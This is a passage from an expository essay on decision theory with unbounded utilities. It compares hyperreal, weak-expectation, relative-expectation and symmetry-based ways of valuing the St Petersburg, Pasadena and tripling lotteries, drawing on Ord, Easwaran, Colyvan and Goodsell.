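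She can divide X into an odd gamble, which pays only if the first head comes on an odd toss, and an even gamble, which pays only if it comes on an even toss. Both have infinite values, which must sum to ω if X is worth ω. She could value each at ω/2, or the odd gamble at ω/3 and the even gamble at 2ω/3, or the odd gamble at √ω and the even gamble at ω − √ω. The first valuation makes her indifferent between the two gambles. Under the others, she would pay any finite amount to exchange the odd gamble for the even one. All three valuations are coherent, so she needs to choose the relative values of infinite gambles as well as finite values for gambles like T.

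This gives some content to Demski's view that an agent may choose which infinite value to give the St Petersburg lottery. In the discussion of *Weird Things About Money*, Demski accepts dropping axioms like continuity and using hyperreal or surreal numbers, two systems that contain infinite numbers. Demski leaves the value to the agent on the grounds that there is no single way to assign expectations to infinite sums of such numbers. The choice of infinite value doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent who never encounters another infinite gamble or outcome. Choosing a value for T does affect behaviour, as it did for Ana and Ben.

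### Ord's hyperreal expectations

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers to calculate infinite values from the prizes and probabilities. Each hyperreal number is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. For example, 1, 2, 3, … represents ω, and 5, 5, 5, … represents 5. Addition and multiplication work place by place. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of places, and an ultrafilter determines which sets are large.

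In this system, the value of an infinite sum is the number that its sequence of partial sums represents. So 1 + 1 + 1 + … is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. The convergent sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1 − 1/2^ω, which is infinitesimally less than 1. One can round such results to the nearest real number.

To find the expectation of a lottery, Ord goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds each level's contribution. The St Petersburg lottery contributes 1 at levels 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing at the others. The running totals are

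0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

After level N, the running total is ⌊log₂ N⌋, the base-2 logarithm of N rounded down to a whole number. After a million levels, it is only 19. The lottery is therefore worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. Ord calls such numbers "lesser infinities". Any positive real chance of an outcome worth ω is better than a St Petersburg ticket.

#### The conventions behind the answer

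The result depends on the order of addition and on where the sum stops. Adding the contributions toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω, as Ord acknowledges. Stopping at level ω/2 would still include every finite prize, but the lottery would be worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 1. Ord has no principled reason for choosing ω, and suggests the choice might be like choosing a particular platinum rod to define the metre.

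The Pasadena game has gains and losses, so the sum needs a limit in each direction. With limits at ω and −ω, the prizes enter the sum in the order of the tosses, and the game's value is infinitesimally close to ln 2, or about 0.693. If the limit for losses is −ω² instead, the sum includes about twice as many losing tosses, and the value falls to about 0.347. Both calculations include every finite prize. Equal limits look more natural, but that does not show that an agent who uses other limits is mistaken.

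#### Sums that swing between signs

Ord discusses the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose partial sums are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If the ultrafilter counts the odd places as large, the sum is (ω + 1)/2. Otherwise, it counts the even places as large, and the sum is −ω/2. The sum is infinite either way, but its sign depends on the ultrafilter.

T behaves the same way. If the limits on gains and losses are equal, the sum up to any level includes the first k prizes for some k, so it equals (1 − (−1.5)ᵏ)/5. At an infinite level, this is positive infinite if k is odd and negative infinite if k is even. No ultrafilter gives 7, −2 or any other finite value. Ana's and Ben's preferences are coherent, but this method cannot produce them.

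Ord describes three ways to treat such sums: leave them undefined, adopt a particular ultrafilter (although nobody can fully specify one), or accept only the claims that hold for every ultrafilter. Ord chooses the third. On this approach, T is determinately not finite, and raising its first prize from 1 to 3 determinately adds 1 to its value. But there is no fact about whether T is better than a guaranteed 0, so an agent who has to choose between them needs some further way to decide.

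Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them make 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equal to (ω + 1)/2 and half make it −ω/2, the average is 1/4, because the infinite parts cancel. The same reasoning would give T a value of 1/5. Ord has not found a satisfactory way to define such an average.

#### A ticket worth as much as an infinite future

An endless future could contain one unit of utility in each of the years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none in any other year. Under hyperreal summation, this future is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, the same as a St Petersburg ticket, so an agent should be willing to exchange the future for the ticket. But the ticket is certain to pay a finite prize, which is infinitely worse than the future she gave up. If the ticket's first prize rises from 2 to 4, it becomes worth one unit more than the future, and she must prefer the ticket.

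This preference violates countable dominance, since every prize in the lottery is worse than the future but the lottery itself is better. Ord considers denying that any guaranteed outcome has a value in this range, but infinite futures naturally have such values. Ord's best guess is that countable dominance fails in infinite cases. Alexander Pruss (2022) proposes another hyperreal treatment, and calls it "not entirely satisfactory". Because countable dominance is a condition on preferences, an agent cannot avoid the conflict just by using a larger number system.

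#### Surreal numbers

The surreal numbers form a still larger ordered field, which includes the real numbers and Cantor's infinite ordinals. Ord suggests developing a version of the theory with them, partly because ω has a more special place in that system. Using them might make the stopping point less arbitrary, but a rule for infinite expectations would still have to specify the order in which terms are added.

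### Equal chances, unequal values

In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe a problem that affects every such system. Let X be the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. Gamble Y pays twice as much as X if a separate fair coin lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails. Gamble Z pays 2 if that same coin lands heads, and twice as much as X if it lands tails.

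| First head in the main game | X | Y and Z if the separate coin lands heads | Y and Z if it lands tails | Y + Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| Toss 2 | 4 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 |
| Toss 3 | 8 | 16 and 2 | 2 and 16 | 18 |
| Toss 4 | 16 | 32 and 2 | 2 and 32 | 34 |

Y pays 2 whenever the separate coin lands tails, which has probability 1/2. It pays 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. X and Z pay the same amounts with the same probabilities, so all three gambles give the same lottery.

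But Y and Z together always pay 2 more than two copies of X. If all three gambles had the same value v, Y and Z together would be worth 2v, while two copies of X plus a guaranteed 2 would be worth 2v + 2. No number in an ordered field satisfies 2v = 2v + 2, because subtracting 2v leaves 0 = 2. The argument uses only addition and subtraction, so it also applies to hyperreal numbers, surreal numbers and power series. The symbol ∞ satisfies the equation only because ∞ minus ∞ is undefined.

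In the discussion of *Weird Things About Money*, Demski mentions a similar difficulty with a quantity defined as one more than the agent's expectation of it. That expectation, v, would have to satisfy v = v + 1, which is impossible even with infinite numbers. X, Y and Z lead to the same kind of equation without self-reference.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove their result without infinite numbers. They call a gamble's value infinite if the agent would buy it at any finite price, and they compare two such gambles by the fair price of their difference. The prices of Y − X and Z − X must add up to 2, so at least one is not 0.

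Since Y and Z differ only in which side of the separate coin pays the larger prizes, an agent might price both Y − X and Z − X at 1. She would then pay up to 1 to exchange X for Y, although the exchange leaves her chance of winning each prize unchanged. Coherence does not require the two prices to be equal. The gains and losses in Y − X both have infinite weighted sums, so dominance permits any real price for it, as it does for T. An agent may price Y − X at 100 and Z − X at −98. Her preferences then reflect which states yield which prizes, and she could not have derived this information from the probabilities and utilities of the prizes.

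The difficulty also arises with biased coins. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct similar gambles for coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. They extend the result to every distribution in which the chances of high-numbered outcomes shrink no faster than for one of these coins. An agent with unbounded utilities who considers such distributions and adds gambles state by state has to distinguish between some gambles that give the same lottery.

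#### The same argument for a convergent sum

A similar example has a very different result when the sum converges. Let N be the gamble that pays n if the first head comes on toss n. Its expected utility is 2. A second gamble pays n + 1 if a separate coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and a third does the reverse. Each gives the same lottery as N, and the two together always pay 2 more than N. If all three gambles have the same value v, then 2v = v + 2, so v must be 2.

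An agent who treats gambles with the same lottery alike must therefore value N at exactly its expected utility, which dominance alone did not require. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, for a coin with any bias, an agent who gives such a game a finite value above its expected utility must distinguish between gambles with the same lottery. So if the agent adds gambles state by state, treating gambles with the same lottery alike determines the value of N and leaves no possible value for X.

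### What an agent who ranks lotteries gives up

An agent can avoid the contradiction by ranking lotteries instead of gambles. X, Y and Z then count as the same lottery, and she has no rule for adding their prizes in each state. Goodsell's complete rankings of lotteries, which satisfy independence and stochastic dominance, show that such preferences are possible.

The cost appears when the prizes double. Let D be the St Petersburg lottery with every prize doubled, so that it pays 4, 8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The original lottery is the same as a fair coin toss between a guaranteed 2 and D. If the original is worth v, linearity requires

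v = ½ × 2 + ½ × (value of D)

and so D is worth 2v − 2. Doubling every prize of an integrable lottery doubles its value, but here the result falls short by 2. Doubling the prizes again gives a lottery worth 4v − 8. After ten doublings, the prizes are 1,024 times as large, and the lottery is worth 1,024 × (v − 10).

Each shortfall is finite, so it is infinitely small compared with v, and an agent may find it easier to accept than paying to exchange X for Y. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require the value of an infinite lottery to double when its prizes do. But she can no longer value a collection of gambles by adding their separate values. For example, two copies of X on the same tosses amount to the lottery D, which is worth 2 less than twice the value of X.

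Ord's method can produce either set of preferences, depending on the order of addition. In the table, λ stands for ⌊log₂ ω⌋, and the last column leaves out an infinitesimal difference in the values of Y and Z.

| Gamble | Value, adding by size of prize | Value, adding by toss |
|---|---|---|
| X | λ | ω |
| Y | λ | ω + 1 |
| Z | λ | ω + 1 |
| X with every prize doubled | 2λ − 2 | 2ω |

Adding by size of prize depends only on the lottery, so X, Y and Z have the same value, and doubling the prizes produces the shortfall of 2. Adding by toss also depends on which state yields each prize. It makes the doubled gamble worth exactly twice as much as X, but it gives Y and Z higher values than X.

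Ord recognises that adding by size of prize does not handle doubling correctly. He suggests instead arranging the states by increasing utility and adding up their contributions by probability, from 0 to 1, which he hopes might give an expectation linear in both utilities and probabilities. But X, Y and Z look identical in this arrangement, so they would have the same value v. Linearity in utilities would then make D worth 2v, while linearity in probabilities would make it worth 2v − 2. The St Petersburg lottery therefore cannot have an exact infinite value that satisfies both kinds of linearity.

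Pedersen and Alexander's theorem does not remove this choice, because their theory concerns gambles and adds them state by state. If the agent treats both coins as fair and independent, every complete set of preferences the theory yields must distinguish between X, Y and Z.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also consider adding axioms to avoid the problem. The Archimedean axiom excludes infinite values but permits a finite value for N above its expected utility. A continuity principle requires the values of a game's shortened versions to approach the value of the full game. This excludes the excess value for N but permits an infinite value for X. Together, the two would force utility to be bounded if the agent also considers lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Seidenfeld and colleagues would prefer a theory between de Finetti's and that of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply bounded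 utility. They describe one candidate, which covers only gambles with finite values, but find it unsatisfactory because it places too many restrictions on probabilities that are not countably additive.

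## Do long-run averages or symmetry pick out one correct value?

Long-run averages pick out a value for the Pasadena game but none for the tripling lottery, T. Two symmetry principles give Pasadena a value of the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) and T a value of 1/5. If those principles are correct, Ana is wrong to value T at 7, and Ben is wrong to value it at −2. But the principles do not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or from dominance, so an agent can accept the axioms and dominance and still reject the symmetry principles.

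### Average winnings over many plays

If someone plays an ordinary lottery many times, their average winnings will probably be close to the lottery's expected utility. Kenny Easwaran showed that average winnings over many plays of the Pasadena game will also probably be close to a particular value, although the game has no expected utility. In *Strong and weak expectations*, he suggested that this long-run average constrains what a single play is worth.

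A number v is a lottery's strong expectation if the average utility over n plays approaches v with probability 1 as n grows. It is the lottery's weak expectation if the probability that this average misses v by more than any given margin shrinks to 0 as n grows. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, point out that a finite strong expectation is the same as the ordinary expected utility, so only weak expectation can give a finite value to lotteries like Pasadena.

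Pasadena has a weak expectation of ln 2, which means that the average over any large number of plays fixed in advance is probably close to ln 2. Over an endless series of plays, however, the average will almost certainly rise above every number at some time and fall below every number at some other time. According to Easwaran, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who may quit whenever she likes can almost guarantee herself any profit, whatever the price per play, while one who must choose the number of plays beforehand can expect about ln 2 per play. Altadena's weak expectation is one unit higher, as dominance requires.

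Easwaran then argues that the weak expectation should guide the price of a single play, because someone who keeps paying slightly more than that for each play will very probably end up behind.

### The tail condition

A lottery has a weak expectation only if very large prizes are rare enough. Vallentyne and Lauwers cite a theorem that states the requirement exactly. A lottery has the weak expectation v if and only if it meets two conditions:

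- The number x, multiplied by the probability of a gain or loss larger than x, shrinks to 0 as x grows. Lotteries that meet this condition have "thin tails".
- If one replaces every gain or loss larger than x with 0, the expected utility of the resulting lottery approaches v as x grows.

The table applies the first condition to three lotteries, with x as the size of the nth prize. The alternating St Petersburg lottery pays −2, 4, −8, 16, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The Pasadena row holds from the second toss onwards, because its first two prizes are the same size.

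| Lottery | Size of the nth prize | Chance of a larger one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2ⁿ/n | 1/2ⁿ | 1/n |
| Alternating St Petersburg | 2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ | 1 |
| Tripling | 3ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2ⁿ | 1.5ⁿ/3 |

Only Pasadena's product shrinks to 0. Pasadena also meets the second condition, because cutting off its large prizes leaves the first terms of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose total approaches ln 2 as the cutoff rises. The other two lotteries fail both conditions. The totals for the alternating St Petersburg lottery keep switching between −1 and 0, and those for T swing ever more widely.

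The same swings appear in T's average winnings. In a million plays, about one game should last exactly 20 tosses. Its prize of about −1.16 billion lowers the average by about 1,160. If a game lasts 21 tosses instead, its prize raises the average by about 3,490. The swings get larger with more plays because the biggest prize grows faster than the number of plays.

*Putting Expectations In Order* (Baker 2007) uses the alternating St Petersburg lottery to argue against a different proposal, that the order of the terms determines a lottery's value. Baker thinks decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, though Nover and Hájek deny this for the Pasadena game. However, Baker concedes that no restriction on the order gives the alternating lottery a value.

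Some lotteries also lack a weak expectation even though the sum of their terms converges in its natural order. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Its terms are the same as Pasadena's, but the probability of a gain or loss larger than n + 1 is 1/(n + 1). Multiplying that probability by n + 1 always gives 1, whereas a weak expectation requires the product to approach 0.

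In 2014 Easwaran proposed a broader rule that covers Arroyo. It cuts off gains and losses at the same size and takes the limit of the resulting expected utilities as the cutoff grows, which Easwaran calls the principal value. The rule applies only to lotteries whose tails meet a weaker condition, which ensures that adding a constant to every prize changes the principal value by that constant. According to Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Easwaran remained agnostic about the rule because he had no principled argument for it. The rule gives no value to T or to the alternating St Petersburg lottery, because these expected utilities don't converge for either lottery.

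### Objections to weak expectations

Sprenger and Heesen argue that weak expectations can guide an agent only if she may ignore very improbable outcomes. Suppose she plays the Pasadena game so many times that her average will be close to ln 2, except in cases with a total probability below one in a million. If she may ignore those cases, she may also ignore the cases where her average falls below some extremely low number, chosen so that these cases are just as improbable. The remaining outcomes have limited losses and unlimited gains, and their expected utility is infinite. If she ignored the highest averages instead, she could make the expected utility negative infinity.

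A defender could insist on ignoring high and low averages evenly. Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes what the defender needs to prove, since it treats one way of ignoring outcomes as privileged. They compare this to the original problem, in which no order of addition is privileged.

The improbable cases also become rarer only slowly. The chance that one of the prizes was large enough to move the average by more than one unit is about 6% after a million plays of Pasadena and about 3% after a billion. The average of any number of plays is also a lottery whose gains and losses both have infinite sums, so repeating the game does not remove what made it hard to value.

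Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects to using results about many plays to value a single play. Using a modified Pasadena game, Alexander argues that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of a single play's value, and that nobody should use it for that purpose without further information about the game.

Sprenger and Heesen still give weak expectations a role, but only for agents with bounded utility, meaning there is a limit to how much utility money can provide. They treat Pasadena's prizes as dollars and consider agents who all prefer more money to less but value it differently. They prove that as the number of plays grows, the price each agent puts on the average payoff approaches the same amount, about $0.69. The agents may still disagree about the value of a single play, because that depends on how much each cares about very large gains and losses.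 Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in that disagreement.

### Comparing gambles by their difference

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) compares two gambles without first valuing either. It subtracts one gamble's prize from the other's in each state and takes the expected utility of the differences. The Altadena game's prize is 1 higher than the Pasadena game's in every state, so Altadena is better by 1 under this theory.

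The method also works where dominance does not apply. For example, Vallentyne and Lauwers compare the St Petersburg gamble with a version that pays slightly less if the first toss lands heads and one unit more if it lands tails.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Altered version | 1.8 | 5 | 9 | 17 | … |
| Difference | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

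Neither gamble dominates the other, but the expected difference is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 in favour of the altered gamble. An agent should therefore pay up to 0.4 to exchange the first gamble for the altered one, although both have infinite expected utility.

Relative expectation does not help Ana and Ben. Comparing T with a guaranteed 7 means subtracting 7 from each of T's prizes, and the result has no expected utility either. Meacham makes the same point about choosing between Pasadena and nothing, and describes two further problems. If one coin determines Altadena's prize and another determines Pasadena's, the expected gains and expected losses from choosing Altadena over Pasadena are both infinite, so the theory no longer ranks Altadena higher. The theory also requires each state to have the same probability whichever option the agent chooses, so it cannot assess a choice between a large bet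 and a small one if a friend will use a favourable coin only for the large bet.

Martin Peterson found another gap in relative expectation theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two games pay the same prizes as St Petersburg, but one adds a free St Petersburg ticket if the first head comes on toss 2, and the other adds it if the first head comes on toss 3. The first game seems better because its bonus is twice as likely. But the difference between the games is infinitely good in one state and infinitely bad in another, so it has no expected value. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek accept that the theory solves only some of the relevant problems.

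Meacham's own theory matches prizes by rank instead of by state. It orders each gamble's prizes from worst to best and takes the expected difference between prizes at the same level of probability. Altadena is then better than Pasadena by 1 even if they depend on different coins. The theory treats gambles that give the same lottery alike, which has a drawback. Suppose an agent who is about to play St Petersburg is offered a fair bet to double her winnings or lose them. Under the theory, she must refuse, and refusing is better by one unit, although she would be indifferent to the same bet once she knew what she had won. Meacham accepts this consequence. For a choice between T and a guaranteed 0, his theory permits either option.

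#### Combining the two ideas

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Easwaran's proposal with Colyvan's by comparing two gambles using the weak expectation of their difference. Suppose a gamble pays, in each state, the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena prize. The difference between this gamble and St Petersburg is the Pasadena game, which has no expected utility but has a weak expectation of ln 2. They therefore judge the gamble better than St Petersburg by ln 2.

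Long-run averages also allow a difference to have a range of values. For example, we can change the signs of Pasadena's prizes so that the running total keeps moving between 0 and 1 without settling. Long-run averages then support the judgement that the game is worth at least 0 and at most 1, but nothing more precise. For T, the range runs from minus infinity to infinity. However many times someone plays it, there is a substantial chance that one huge gain outweighs everything else, and a substantial chance that one huge loss does.

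Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively suggest that the only comparisons that hold are those that long-run averages support. If so, T is not better than, worse than, or exactly as good as any guaranteed amount, including 0. An agent who ranks all lotteries, as Ana and Ben do, then makes some comparisons that have no basis.

The suggestion also has a surprising result for the two-sided St Petersburg gamble. Each loss in this gamble is as likely as the gain of the same size, so reversing all the signs leaves the chance of each prize unchanged. Yet Vallentyne and Lauwers deny that the original and reversed gambles are equally good, because the average difference between them does not converge.

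Vallentyne and Lauwers partly disagree about the foundation of their theory. Vallentyne finds it compelling to value a lottery at its finite weak expectation, while Lauwers finds this compelling only for single-stage lotteries.

### Two symmetry principles

In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell complains that rules like Colyvan's, Easwaran's and Meacham's are not fundamental. They may well be true, but one would expect to derive them from more basic principles. *Symmetries of Value* proposes two such principles.

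Both concern how outcomes are spaced. Goodsell imagines four outcomes: Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven. Coal is a quarter of the way from Death to Heaven, meaning it is exactly as good as a 1/4 chance of Heaven and a 3/4 chance of Death. Cake is halfway. A second set, Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia, is closer together but spaced in the same proportions. If only these proportions matter, an agent who prefers one lottery over the first set to another should have the same preference after each outcome is replaced with its counterpart in the second set (Death with Bread, Coal with Cake, and so on).

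In terms of utility, such a replacement multiplies every prize by some number and adds a constant. The two principles are:

- **Positive affine invariance.** If one multiplies every prize in two lotteries by the same positive number and adds the same constant, their ranking stays the same.
- **Negative affine anti-invariance.** If the multiplier is negative, the ranking reverses.

Expected utility has both properties wherever it exists. The principles extend them to lotteries that have no expected utility.

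#### Changing the scale and changing the prizes

The first principle is not trivial, even though utility has no fixed zero or unit. Changing the unit changes only the numbers that describe the outcomes. If Ana starts measuring utility in units half as large, T's prizes become 2, −6, 18 and so on, and its value becomes 14, but her preferences stay the same.

Doubling the prizes while keeping the unit replaces the outcomes with different ones, which gives a new lottery, 2T. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and stochastic dominance allow Ana to value T at 7 and 2T at −100. Positive affine invariance, however, requires her to value 2T at 14 if she values T at 7.

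According to Goodsell, other authors have blurred this distinction. Easwaran, for example, started from the fact that utility has no natural zero or unit and concluded that adding a constant to every prize in a gamble should add the same constant to the gamble's value. Goodsell finds this conclusion attractive but denies that it follows. A theory that violated it would have to treat some feature of outcomes besides their spacing as relevant, and nobody has identified such a feature.

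#### The background axioms

Goodsell adds the principles to his usual axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence, stochastic dominance, and expected utility for finite lotteries. He also assumes that every real number is the utility of some outcome, so multiplying the prizes or adding to them always yields outcomes that exist.

These axioms neither imply the symmetry principles nor contradict them. Even with relative expectation, weak expectation or principal values added, the axioms would not imply the principles. The second principle implies the first, because reversing a ranking twice restores it.

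### Exact values for alternating lotteries

The alternating St Petersburg lottery contains a copy of itself with every prize multiplied by −2. The first toss gives −2 with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the prizes are 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Suppose the lottery were better than a guaranteed −1/2. Multiplying both by −2 reverses the ranking, so the remaining lottery would be worse than a guaranteed 1. The whole lottery would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, and this contradicts the assumption. Assuming the lottery is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. Since the ranking is complete, the lottery must be exactly as good as −1/2.

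T has the same structure. It gives a prize of 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise a copy of T with every prize multiplied by −3.

1. Suppose T is better than 1/5.
2. By negative affine anti-invariance, the copy is worse than −3/5.
3. By independence, T is worse than an even chance of 1 or −3/5.
4. That chance is worth 1/2 − 3/10 = 1/5, so T is worse than 1/5, which contradicts the first step.

If T were worse than 1/5, the same steps would make it better than 1/5. So T is worth exactly 1/5.

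Solving v = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3v), where v is T's value, gives the same answer. But the argument above is stronger, because it doesn't assume that T's value is a real number. It also rules out infinite values, and values like 1/5 + 1/ω that differ from 1/5 by an infinitesimal.

Ana's preferences violate the symmetry after the first toss. Her value of 7 for T commits her to valuing the remaining lottery after one tail at 13, but by symmetry it should be worth −3 × 7 = −21. Ben is committed to −5, but symmetry requires 6. In general, if an agent's value for T is too high by d, linearity makes her value for the remaining lottery too high by 2d, while symmetry makes it too low by 3d, so the two agree only if d is 0.

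The same method gives a value to every version of T with a bent coin. If the coin lands tails with probability q, the lottery is worth

(1 − q) / (1 + 3q).

When q is below 1/3, the formula gives the lottery's ordinary expected utility, which is about 0.37 at q = 0.3. The sum stops converging at 1/3, but the formula continues smoothly, giving 0.2 for a fair coin and about 0.03 for a coin that lands tails 90% of the time. Without the symmetry principles, Ana had to choose a separate number for every q from 1/3 up to 1.

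The argument by contradiction depends on the alternating signs. A lottery that pays 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on is an even chance of 1 or a copy of itself with every prize tripled. The corresponding equation, v = ½ + 3v/2, has the solution −1, which is absurd for a lottery with only gains. No contradiction arises here, because if the lottery is better than −1, then so is the even chance of 1 or the tripled copy. By dominance, the lottery is better than any guaranteed amount.

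#### Mirror images and added constants

Reversing the sign of every payoff in the two-sided St Petersburg lottery leaves the lottery unchanged. If it were better than 0, it would also have to be worse than 0, so it is worth exactly 0. Goodsell's background axioms alone allowed it to have any real value, or to rank above or below every outcome. Vallentyne and Lauwers would not rank it against 0.

The principles also imply that adding one unit to every prize in a lottery raises its value by exactly one unit, which dominance alone did not guarantee. Let X be the St Petersburg lottery, and let X + 1 be the same lottery with one unit added to every prize.

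Let −X be the mirror image of X, with the sign of every prize reversed. An even chance of X or −X is worth 0, and so is an even chance of X + ½ or its mirror image, −X − ½. Adding ½ to every prize in the second mixture turns it into an even chance of X + 1 or −X, worth ½. Replacing X with X + 1 in the first mixture therefore raises its value by exactly ½.

Symmetry does not solve every problem with the St Petersburg lottery. The lottery is still better than every guaranteed amount, and independence still implies that doubling its prizes less than doubles its value.

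### The value of Pasadena

Pasadena is not an exact mixture of a guaranteed prize and a copy of itself, so the argument takes more steps. It also needs L1 continuity, Goodsell's condition that a lottery's value is determined by the values of lotteries that closely approach it. With that condition, the symmetry principles imply Colyvan's rule. Under this rule, if the prizes of two lotteries can be paired so that the differences have an expected utility, the first lottery is better than the second by that amount.

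Goodsell first makes Pasadena's losses slightly larger. In the resulting lottery, which he calls Highland Park, the prizes are 2, −4, 8/3, −16/3, 32/5, −64/5 and so on. Each loss is now twice the gain before it and half as likely. The changes reduce the expected utility by

(1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + (1/5 − 1/6) + … = ln 2.

All the terms in this sum are positive, so their order doesn't matter. Highland Park is therefore worse than Pasadena by ln 2, and the remaining step is to show that Highland Park is worth 0.

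Let Q be the lottery over only Highland Park's gains, with their probabilities scaled to add to 1. Highland Park gives Q with probability 2/3, and otherwise Q with every prize multiplied by −2. The first step is to compare Q with a lottery that gives 4Q with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. When their prizes are paired, the differences have an expected utility of 0, so the two lotteries are equally good.

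Q is exactly as good as an even chance of 2Q or 0. Suppose Q were better. Then, with every prize doubled, 2Q would be better than an even chance of 4Q or 0. Q would therefore be better than a 1/4 chance of 4Q and a 3/4 chance of 0, but Q and that gamble are equally good. Assuming that Q is worse leads to a contradiction in the same way.

One can therefore replace Q in Highland Park with that even chance. The resulting lottery gives 2Q, the mirror image of 2Q, and 0 with probability 1/3 each. This lottery is its own mirror image, so it is worth 0, and Pasadena is worth ln 2.

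Alan Hájek had already noted several other proposals that value the Pasadena game at ln 2. Goodsell's proof partly explains why they agree, because anyone who accepts the symmetry principles and L1 continuity must also accept this value. Goodsell leaves open whether the same assumptions imply Easwaran's rules in general.

| Lottery | Weak expectation | Principal value | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
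| Pasadena | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2, with L1 continuity |
| Arroyo | none | ln 2 | ln 2, with L1 continuity |
| Two-sided St Petersburg | none | 0, but the tail condition fails | 0 |
| Alternating St Petersburg | none | none | −1/2 |
| Tripling | none | none | 1/5 |

### Why the principles are consistent

Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with one another, even though they are strong enough to settle so many cases, by constructing a ranking that satisfies all of them, including L1 continuity.

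He starts with an incomplete ranking that cuts off gains and losses at the same size and compares the expected utilities of what remains, ignoring differences that shrink to zero as the cut-off grows. This ranking satisfies everything except completeness. For example, it doesn't rank T against 1/5, because T's totals keep moving above and below 1/5.

The next step is to add a comparison between two lotteries, A and B, that the ranking does not order. Let D be the vector A − B, so that ranking A above B means calling D good. Symmetry then requires that multiplying D's prizes by any positive number gives a good vector, and that multiplying them by any negative number gives a bad one. By independence, adding good vectors or subtracting bad ones gives another good vector. A contradiction would arise if one such combination, F(D), were already good in the original ranking while another, G(D),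 were already bad.

The existing ranking cannot force two opposite answers about D. Suppose F(D) were good and G(D) were bad. Then G(F(D)) would be good and F(G(D)) would be bad. But multiplying prizes by 2 and then by −3 has the same effect as multiplying by −3 and then by 2, so G(F(D)) and F(G(D)) are the same vector, which cannot be both good and bad. One can therefore always add a consistent answer about D, and Zorn's lemma extends this process to a complete ranking. Adding constants to the prizes needs no separate step, because the original ranking already determines its effect.

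The proof also shows that symmetry leaves some choices open. One example is a lottery with the same probabilities and prize sizes as T, but with signs that come in ever longer runs: one gain, two losses, three gains, four losses and so on. Its total is hugely positive if it is cut off after a long run of gains and hugely negative if it is cut off after a long run of losses, and the same is true of any fixed combination of its stretched copies. No such combination therefore settles whether the lottery is better than a guaranteed 0, and complete rankings that satisfy both symmetry principles can disagree about it.

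### Is rejecting the symmetry a mistake?

Ana's values satisfy independence and need not violate dominance, and no one can exploit her choice of 7 with a finite set of trades. If she is mistaken, it must be because she has no good reason to treat similar lotteries differently.

Goodsell's case against her is that she ranks T above a guaranteed 5 but does not reverse that ranking when every prize is multiplied by −3. She values the resulting lottery at 13 and so ranks it above a guaranteed −15, whereas symmetry would rank it below. She must therefore think that something besides the spacing of the outcomes matters, and it is fair to ask what.

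She could answer that zero is special to her because it represents her present situation, and that she is optimistic about gambles in which both gains and losses from that point are unlimited. This attitude would never show in her choices between finite lotteries, where she maximises expected utility. Her utilities were derived from those choices, so they measure how outcomes contribute to finite lotteries and need not capture everything she cares about in infinite ones.

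This defence is more convincing for preferences than for judgements about what is really better. Goodsell describes decision theory as a branch of ethics about which risks are worth taking. If Ana claims that T really is better than a guaranteed 5, she needs to explain why the facts about value support her number over Ben's. If she is only reporting what she wants, an unexplained preference is less of a problem, since agents need no further reason for many of their preferences between outcomes.

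Ana can also keep part of the symmetry by valuing gambles instead of lotteries. When she adds gambles state by state, multiplying every prize in T by −3 gives a gamble worth −21, as symmetry requires. The rest of her original game after one tail is still worth 13. These two prospects offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, yet she would pay up to 34 units to swap the first for the second. The derivation of 1/5 assumes that they are equally good, because Goodsell's theory ranks only lotteries.

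Meacham considers it almost beyond doubt that gambles offering equal chances of equal prizes are equally choiceworthy. He argues that if someone cares only about money, only her chance of receiving each amount could matter to her. Vallentyne and Lauwers reject that principle for gambles without finite weak expectations. The St Petersburg gambles X, Y and Z showed that an agent with unbounded utilities who adds gambles state by state has to distinguish between some such gambles anyway. That agent can't criticise Ana merely for doing the same, although Ana could avoid it by valuing T at 1/5.

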